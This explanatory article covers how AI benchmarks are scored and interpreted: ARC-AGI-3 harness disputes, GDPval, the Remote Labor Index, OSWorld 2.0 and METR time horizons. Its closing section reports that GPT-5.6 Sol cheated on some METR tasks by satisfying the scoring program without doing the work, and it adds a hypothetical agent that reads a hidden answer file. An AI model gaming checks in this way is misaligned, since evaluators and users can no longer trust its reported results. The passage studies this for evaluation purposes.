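where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the AI system took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. Squaring makes waste expensive, and the limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. ARC Prize also halts a system that has used five times the human median on a level, so the least it can earn for finishing one is about 4%.

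Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. The total cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels completed. A system that plays the first three levels as well as a person and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average across all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model that reasons at length before pressing a key gets the same score as if it had pressed that key immediately.

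The human baseline comes from members of the public whom ARC Prize paid to play at a test centre in San Francisco. During development, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, with a median attempt of 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished.

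ARC Prize's statement that humans solve 100% of the games means that at least one person has solved each game, though an individual tester could fail many of them. The baseline for a level excludes people who gave up on it. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the way ARC Prize builds the baseline makes an average well below 100% likely. A system that scores close to 100% has done considerably better than the typical tester.

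### From half a percent to nearly full marks

No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its March release. The paper's April revision puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro second with 0.40%. In the first published figures, Gemini was ahead of Claude, 0.37% to 0.25%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. The next models also scored no higher than 0.50%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

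GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next model, raised the record to 7.8%, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it at only one reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model deliberates before it replies. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had finished before. In some of them it translated the display into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

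On 3 September ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra with each of two harnesses. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score on the semi-private games and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
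| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

More deliberation made the runs cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer moves, so ARC Prize paid for fewer calls to the model. Reasoning effort mattered a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none, as reported in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% is weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

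With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize observed that Astra reduced each game to a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state.

Astra's advantage is in the number of actions it takes, which ARC Prize deliberately uses as a single measure of data, time, computing and risk. But hiring a person to learn the new games would still have been cheaper. The cheapest run in the table cost about $315 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers were paid roughly $13 to $21 a game ($115 to $140 for a session that averaged nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved).

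Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October. In November it adds Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. Whether these scores can be compared with Astra's 62.7% depends on which harness produced them.

Smaller models remain far behind. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that drop may come from the change from still puzzles to long games, but anyone judging the model by the older tests would still have badly overestimated how well it handles unfamiliar tasks.

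### What the harness keeps between moves

Before each reply, a reasoning model tests ideas and makes plans in private working text. It can use that text on its next move only if the harness or the provider's software sends it back, and the two harnesses differ on this point.

OpenAI raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model received a record of its past moves with brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the earliest moves.

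Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text, when two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products were switched on. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private working text in the conversation. The second, compaction, replaces a history that has grown too long with a summary, where the official harness cut it.

The jump from 7.8% to 38.3% therefore reflects a change in both the games and the settings. ARC Prize measured the lower figure on the semi-private games, and OpenAI measured the higher one on the public games. Only the step from 13.3% to 38.3% isolates the effect of the settings. The difference in games also undermines the claim, reported by The Decoder, that Sol had overtaken Opus 5's 30.2%. ARC Prize's April paper calls the private games significantly more difficult, but its current testing policy describes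 the public ones as harder. Sol's scores on the official harness, 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, fit the paper's account.

By September the foundation had named the two approaches the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the model company's own features to compact long histories and to keep the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved both ways, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and was about 3.7 times as fast.

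According to TNW, the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, an eightfold rise between two models from the same company. Many news outlets, including TNW by its own admission, had earlier compared Sol's 7.8% with a 99.9% score for Astra that came from a different harness.

### Whether retained reasoning counts as outside help

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it excluded harnesses from its official scores. It argued that a future AGI would not need people to prepare it for each new kind of task, and it had evidence of how much such preparation can distort a result. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness while looking at three of the public games. On a variant of another game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without the harness and 97.1% with it. On a further game, it scored zero either way. The Duke team's strategy worked only on some games, so the 97.1%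 partly reflected the team's ingenuity.

Retained reasoning is different because it contains nothing about the games except what the model worked out while playing. Chollet made roughly the same distinction in his reply to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that were not designed for the benchmark, provided every user of the API (the interface through which outside programmers use a model) can switch them on.

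The Duke harness breaks this rule, while OpenAI's two settings appear to satisfy it. Live Science calls the Provider Adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW describes its features as documented and open to any developer. The accounts may be compatible, since a paying customer can turn on the features for an OpenAI model but presumably cannot use them with a competitor's model.

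Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that its general-purpose harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The figure is self-reported, and outside developers have only the public games to practise on. If it holds up, much of the ability that impressed people in Astra was already present in Opus 5, a July model, but the model needed a harness that let it keep track of the game. This case is harder to classify under Chollet's rule because an assessor would have to inspect the configuration and find out whether anyone adjusted it after seeing ARC's games.

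OpenAI wants more than permission to use these settings. Bigio and Sanders recommend that people comparing models rely on tests with the settings switched on, because customers use the models that way and OpenAI trains them that way. The advice suits OpenAI, but it is sound for testing whether a system can learn. The human testers remembered their plans from one key press to the next, so a test that makes the model forget its plans each time is a poor measure of the humans' advantage.

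ARC Prize defended the standard setup on the grounds that identical conditions make comparisons between models fair. Chollet conceded that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he can accept as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The 62.7% score is the relevant one for someone choosing a model to run in their own harness, though it also reflects how well Astra decides what to write down. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with the software OpenAI supplies.

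### How to run and report a novelty test

The first step is to describe the system under test precisely enough for someone else to repeat the run, including the model, harness, reasoning effort, any tools, task set and date. Others can check a result labelled "GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, Standard harness, no added tools, semi-private games, 3 September 2026". Without these details, conflicting scores can circulate, as they did when Astra launched. TNW found that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3 and the published post gave 99.99%, while Chollet mentioned 66% for the Standard harness in his own post. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for maximum effort, 99.9% for high effort and 62.7% for the Standard harness. *Fortune* found that other scores changed after the launch. These changes were OpenAI's edits to its own announcement, not corrections by ARC Prize.

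The tester should then run the system in both a minimal common harness and the harness its maker recommends, and publish both scores with their costs. ARC Prize now labels the two conditions separately. It should also explain its spending limit, because its policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000 and every Astra run in the table cost more than that.

It is harder to check whether the system trained on similar tasks. ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private games over time, since a shrinking gap can mean that the hidden games have leaked or that developers have trained for them. It also requires companies not to retain the games they receive during testing. But the comparison does not help when a system scores nearly 100% on both sets, or when a developer has generated thousands of lookalike games to train on, which would raise both scores. ARC Prize suspects this happened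 with the earlier puzzles. Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning for knowledge it should not have, like Gemini's colour code. This can reveal familiarity with similar tasks but cannot rule it out. The most convincing check is to test the model on a new kind of game that nobody had seen when the model finished training.

A company can run a similar test on a small scale by inventing a customs form for a fictional country, with its own rules and a few exceptions. It would give the same two-page handover note to its invoice agent and to several new employees, then count the mistakes, the requests for help and the number of forms each needed before getting them right. Because the agent cannot have seen the form before, the company would learn more about how it handles new tasks from a good result than from another thousand correct invoices.

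### Why full marks are not proof of AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test (scoring so high that it can no longer separate good systems from better ones) would not prove that a system was AGI. It repeated this when Astra saturated the test. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The benchmark is better at showing that a system falls short of AGI than at showing that it has reached it. The foundation can still look as if it is moving the goalposts, particularly as it had said that its official scores should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it builds each test to find a gap between machines and people. A system that fails a game ordinary people solve in eight minutes has such a gap. Passing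 should raise anyone's estimate of how general the system is, but it shows only that this particular gap has closed, because the test covers one family of games out of all the skills in the definition.

The foundation also notes that these games are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result, and that each has a fixed goal that the player either reaches or does not. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Even ordinary office work is less predictable than these games. A supplier may answer the same query differently on two days or change its prices while the agent is deciding what to do. The agent also gets no automatic confirmation that it has settled a dispute correctly, as a player does when a game moves to the next level.

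## Measuring how much digital work a system can do

Testers can also measure office work directly by giving a system tasks that employers and clients pay people to do. These tests are relevant to the OpenAI charter's standard for AGI, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, linked OpenAI's claim for GPT-6 Astra to that standard.

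A full test of that claim would start from a list of all paid work, weighted by wages. The assessor would draw a fair sample of tasks, have both the system and experienced people do them, and have qualified graders judge which results are better without knowing who produced them. Nobody has run such a test. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and OSWorld 2.0 each do part of it, and all three cover only work on a computer.

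### The share of all work behind a score

Suppose that digital work earns 40% of all wages and that a system does better than people at 70% of digital work, also measured by wages. Both figures are invented. The system's share of all work is then

$$0.40 \times 0.70 = 0.28$$

The same system outperforms people at 70% of digital work and 28% of all work. If an announcement cited the first figure, a critic could respond that the second falls well short of "most". With these figures, even a system that beat people at every digital task would reach only 40% of all work. The claim can then be true of a digital system only if physical work is excluded, and the charter leaves open whether it is.

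The share shrinks again if the test covers only some kinds of digital work. If its tasks represent half of digital work, a score of 70% shows superiority at 14% of all work (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.70). The system may be just as good at the untested half, but the score isn't evidence of that.

### GDPval

GDPval comes closest to the charter because OpenAI built it from wage data. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, and they ended up with 44 occupations overall. They had the model GPT-4o label every task listed for an occupation in a US Department of Labor database as digital or not. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and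 frequency.

Workers in the 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year, but that figure overstates how much work the test covers. It includes wages for non-digital tasks, which may make up as much as 40% of an occupation's tasks.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model is given the client's request and a price list, and it must find the relevant World Health Organization standards online and produce a spreadsheet.

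An expert in the same occupation then ranks the model's work against a professional's, with both unlabeled. A comparison takes more than an hour. The grading isn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The best model at launch in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. The website Argus Report gives a secondhand figure of 83% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March.

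These percentages include ties. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% is 60% wins and 14% ties, and GPT-5.2's 71%, at its highest effort setting, is 50% wins and 21% ties. If "outperform" in the charter means doing better, ties shouldn't count, and GPT-5.2 outperformed the experts in only half of the comparisons. But a system can equal a human expert while scoring well below 100%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and score 57% with ties included. GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher than that, so it was already ahead of the experts on these tasks.

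When OpenAI launched Astra and announced AGI, it published no score for the model on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contain about forty other test results. The company may have considered GDPval too easy by then.

In November OpenAI reported results from GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than September's GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The gain alone doesn't show whether the model outperforms people, because it could take a score from 40% to 46% or from 85% to 91%.

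### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of real jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork supplied past work, and the testers kept 240 of 550 projects. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, which took the freelancer a reported 60 hours. Another wanted "Singing in the Rain" arranged for a particular list of instruments. The median project took 11.5 hours and paid $200.

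An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. They vote on whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of projects. Agents handed in amateurish drawings, videos that stopped early, and house designs that changed from one view to the next. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reproduces the ranking of 10 November, in which Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

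The model that OpenAI presented as the start of the AGI era produced acceptable work on 20.8% of projects, which is strong evidence against the claim that it outperforms people at most digital work. A second freelancer would not score 100% either, because reviewers would sometimes prefer the first one's version. The freelancers were also experienced, with at least 2,000 hours on Upwork, so the test compares the model with good professionals rather than average workers. Even so, an equally skilled human could expect to score far higher than the model did.

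Some of the early improvement came from the harness. At launch the testers allowed $30 of computing per project and, according to Brand and Burnham, one hour. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that for the July results, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first one revised it. A better harness was not enough by itself, since Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the launch models and still managed only about 4%.

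The automation rate also counts a logo the same as an architectural project. Half of the projects paid $200 or less, so those 120 accounted for at most $24,000 of the set's $143,991 total. An agent that completed only those projects would do half the projects but at most about a sixth of the work by value. Scale Labs also measures dollars earned, which would be better for a claim about economic value.

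The Center for AI Safety says that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen replies that this is a forecast, and that a score of 41% on these projects doesn't mean AI can do 41% of remote work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out physical work, jobs that involve talking to the client, and jobs whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. At 41.3%, the score can double only once more, and nobody knows whether the remaining projects are harder than those agents can already do.

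### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate ordinary software, which is what the invoice agent has to do. It contains 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Agents needed fewer than 30 steps on average in the first version and now need more than 250, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Most tasks require the agent to carry information between at least two applications or services. The testers also run 31 websites of their own for the agent to use.

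A workflow can be scored by full completion, which gives credit only if everything is right at the end, or by partial credit, which gives credit for each step done correctly. In an invented example, ten tasks each have four steps: find the invoice, match it to the order, correct the mismatch and file the payment. One agent does the first three steps of every task but never files a payment. Another finishes seven tasks, does half of an eighth and fails the rest. Both earn 75% with partial credit, but the first agent's full-completion score is 0% and the second's is 70%. An accounts department could use the second agent for some of its work, but it would have to finish every case itself if it used the first.

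Claude Opus 4.8 reportedly had the best full-completion score when the benchmark launched, 20.6%. Months later, OpenAI's launch page for Astra gave a score of 72.6%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's includes partial credit and comes from a later release of the benchmark, using only the "offline" subset of tasks that work without internet access. Astra's full-completion score on that subset could be anything up to 72.6%.

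OpenAI's table compares Astra with other models on the same subset and measure. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, 2.4 points below Astra. Astra's clearest improvement over Sol was in speed. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol took about 75.

The table compares the three tests.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
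| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations wrote them | Past paid projects on Upwork | Professional desktop workflows |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 11.5 hours (median) | 1.6 hours (median) |
| Success means | An expert prefers the system's work or calls a tie | A reasonable client would accept it as at least as good | The right end result, in full or in part |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | 20.6%, full completion |
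| Recent top score | 74% (February 2026); 83% secondhand (March) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 72.6%, partial credit, offline subset (September 2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra | None published at launch | 20.8% | 72.6%, as above |

### How the grader changes the answer

Human graders respond to appearance as well as substance. In the original GDPval results, GPT-5 was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.1 won overall, helped by better layout and formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to look over its files before submitting them, which eliminated the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by five points. The gain is legitimate, since a client would reasonably reject a report full of black squares. But a finance director who cares mainly about correct sums might have ranked the models differently. Brand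 and Burnham note that little is known about how much the experts judged the work as paying customers would and how much they relied on superficial qualities.

Experts also disagree with one another. Pairs of GDPval graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement for the Remote Labor Index, but when almost every project fails, graders can agree most of the time just by failing nearly everything. The best model now passes two projects in five, so the agreement rate will be more informative if it stays high.

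Human grading is slow and expensive, so testers would like a model to do it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The center adjusted the judge until its pass rate for four older systems matched the human graders' 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did.

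One project shows how a judge can go wrong. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model in specialist software and inspect it to notice this. Current agents are worst at operating such software, so the judge tends to share the weaknesses of the agents it grades.

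This problem may also affect OSWorld 2.0. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a study of a new harness, used the same model, qwen3.7-plus, to do the tasks, play the user who answers the agent's questions, and serve in the benchmark's evaluator. This may not have inflated the scores, but using a different model for the last two roles would have been safer.

The choice of test can decide which model looks better. Agents' Last Exam consists of professional tasks supplied by experts. Fixed programs grade some of the work and AI judges grade the rest, comparing an agent's files with hidden reference answers. On the exam's partial-credit measure, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, which puts GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 almost level. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5.2 completed twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra. The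 two tests use different kinds of work and different graders, and either could explain why the results differ. The Agents' Last Exam leaderboard also dropped nine of the 122 tasks from Fable's total because a fallback model had handled them, so the two models' scores on that test don't cover the same work.

### Why finished tasks are not finished jobs

An employee does more than complete tasks that come with full instructions. Somebody has to notice that a report is needed, find out what the client really wants, check the result and take the blame if it is wrong. Brand and Burnham expect that even a system with perfect scores on these tests would change office jobs rather than replace them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

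*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) came closer to testing a job. It gave six models real tasks from Hong's employer, the research institute Epoch AI. None of them met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. Work at a research institute is not typical of the economy, but a system that outperforms people at most work would probably have met the standard.

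When AI speeds up one part of a programmer's job, the output of finished software may rise much less. In July 2026, He and colleagues found that pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) among 802 developers were at 2.09 times the baseline. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Pull requests and coding activity are intermediate steps toward the releases that reach users.

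Simple arithmetic can produce a gap of this size. If coding activity rises by 180%, programmers get through 2.8 times as much of it as before. Assume, purely for illustration, that coding makes up 36% of the effort behind a release and that nothing else gets faster. The number of releases is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.30$$

which is a rise of 30%. The rest of the effort, such as review, testing and deciding what to build, sets the limit. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang did not necessarily find this division of effort, and other causes could produce the same gap, for instance if much of the additional code were of little use.

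The market that supplies the Remote Labor Index's projects has changed less than one might expect from the scores. Siddiq and Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Price became a better predictor of who got hired, while qualifications, work history and client ratings became worse ones. The data end before the release of Fable 5 and Astra.

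More recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion. In a September survey, PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45% of digital freelancers said they had more work than a year earlier and 15% said they had less. Clients had asked 28.7% to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply, and 36.6% had been asked to fix or finish something AI had produced, as one would expect of systems that can do most of a task but not all of it. Because the survey covered working freelancers, it will tend to miss those who have given up freelancing.

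Defenders of a strong claim about AI can reply that organisations adapt slowly. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments their rules. On this view, a 30% rise in releases reflects how software companies currently work, and they may get far more from the same model once they reorganise. This is a good reply to anyone who treats output figures as a measure of what a system can do. It doesn't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index or at Epoch, where graders judged the work itself and agents could succeed without any organisation changing.

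### Common errors in reading these scores

Some test items are faulty or give the system help that a worker wouldn't have had. Over half of GDPval's tasks require online research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public ones are set at a date that has since passed. One is to write a forward-looking analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier once that period is over. Two tasks relied on web pages that were no longer accessible. OpenAI has also published the 220 tasks it grades models on, so developers can practise on them.

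Most of the Remote Labor Index's projects are private, and the testers block websites that show the original freelancers' work, although copies may exist elsewhere. Scale Labs states that only the 230 private projects count towards the ranking. The Center for AI Safety first gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, in *AISN #76*, and later as 15.8%. The first figure matches 37 projects out of 230 and the second matches 38 out of 240, which suggests that the later score includes the ten public projects. Including them can shift a score by about four points at most, which is small overall but matters when comparing two models only a point apart.

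People also treat a single task as representative of months of work. These GDPval and Remote Labor Index tasks all begin with a complete brief, and the system gets no reply from the client before it submits the result. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the prompt. The benchmark APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, surrounds each banking, consulting or law task with irrelevant files and half-finished projects. The best model scored 30% on it in February 2026, when the top GDPval score was 74%. The added material may account for part of that difference, but Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

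How long a task takes people is a poor measure of how difficult it is for an agent. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some art and programming jobs that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. This complicates the use of time horizons, which rank systems by the length of the tasks they can complete.

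The hardest error to correct is that benchmarks favor work that is easy to grade. The Remote Labor Index requires results that a reviewer can see or hear, so it contains many videos, designs and 3D models. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, confidential personal data, a company's own software or conversations with colleagues. These omissions could make the systems look more capable than they are, because an agent that writes a good report may be bad at calming an angry supplier. The selection of tasks could also make them look less capable, since the Remote Labor Index concentrates on visual work, where models are weaker than with text.

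A company can avoid much of this by sampling its own work at random. For the invoice agent, it would take two hundred of last month's cases as they arrived, including disputes, missing receipts and cases settled over the phone. Both the agent and an experienced clerk would handle every case, and a supervisor would compare the results without knowing who produced them. Cases that the agent could not attempt would count as failures. If the company then weighted each case by the time staff had spent on it, the score would measure the share of the department's work that the agent can do, including cases that are hard to test.

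## Measuring how long and how reliably a system works

A score on a test of office work gives the share of tasks that a system can do. An employer also needs to know how long a job it can give the system without splitting it up, and how often the system will fail when it repeats the same job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures job length with the time horizon, which is the length of job that a system completes at a stated success rate. The length of a job is the time a skilled human would need to do it.

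The time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish an eight-hour task in a few hours. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, an agent that processes invoices for a month has done a task of a few minutes many times.

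### From timed people to a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, it counts as a 60-minute task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

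METR then tests the agent by choosing a harness, adjusting it on a small set of practice tasks, and running the agent six times on every task in a larger set. A program scores each run, and human reviewers examine the runs that look like cheating.

The third step is to fit a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to

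$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction is 1/2.

The last step is to read the horizons off the curve. If $h$ is two hours and $k$ is 1, the curve gives 80% success on 30-minute tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, and its 50% horizon is two hours.

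A system's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%, even when the task's length matches the system's 50% horizon. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The measured values and their ceiling

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The first five rows of the table come from that release. The sixth comes from METR's website, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last is METR's May 2026 estimate.

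| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

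The growth in time horizons is far larger than the uncertainty, but the individual values are imprecise. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated recent models' horizons, which lowered some by as much as 20%. The choice of tasks matters more. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the old task set and 214 minutes on the new one, a 55% increase even though the model hadn't changed.

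METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Finding the point where a model succeeds half the time requires both tasks it usually completes and tasks it usually fails, and the best models now fail at very few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. David Rein of METR stressed that the Opus 4.6 measurement is extremely noisy.

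METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time is secondhand, but it is in line with METR's January estimates of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

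### What counts as success

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work as intended. In June 2026, METR calculated that the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, about 71 hours if METR dropped them, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

In a hypothetical case, an agent attempts a long task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once, and finds the hidden answer file in the other three runs. Its success rate is 2/6 (33%) if those three runs count as failures, 2/3 (67%) if they are dropped, and 5/6 (83%) if they count as successes. When the model fails few tasks in the set, changes of this size can shift the task length at which the curve crosses 50% by several days.

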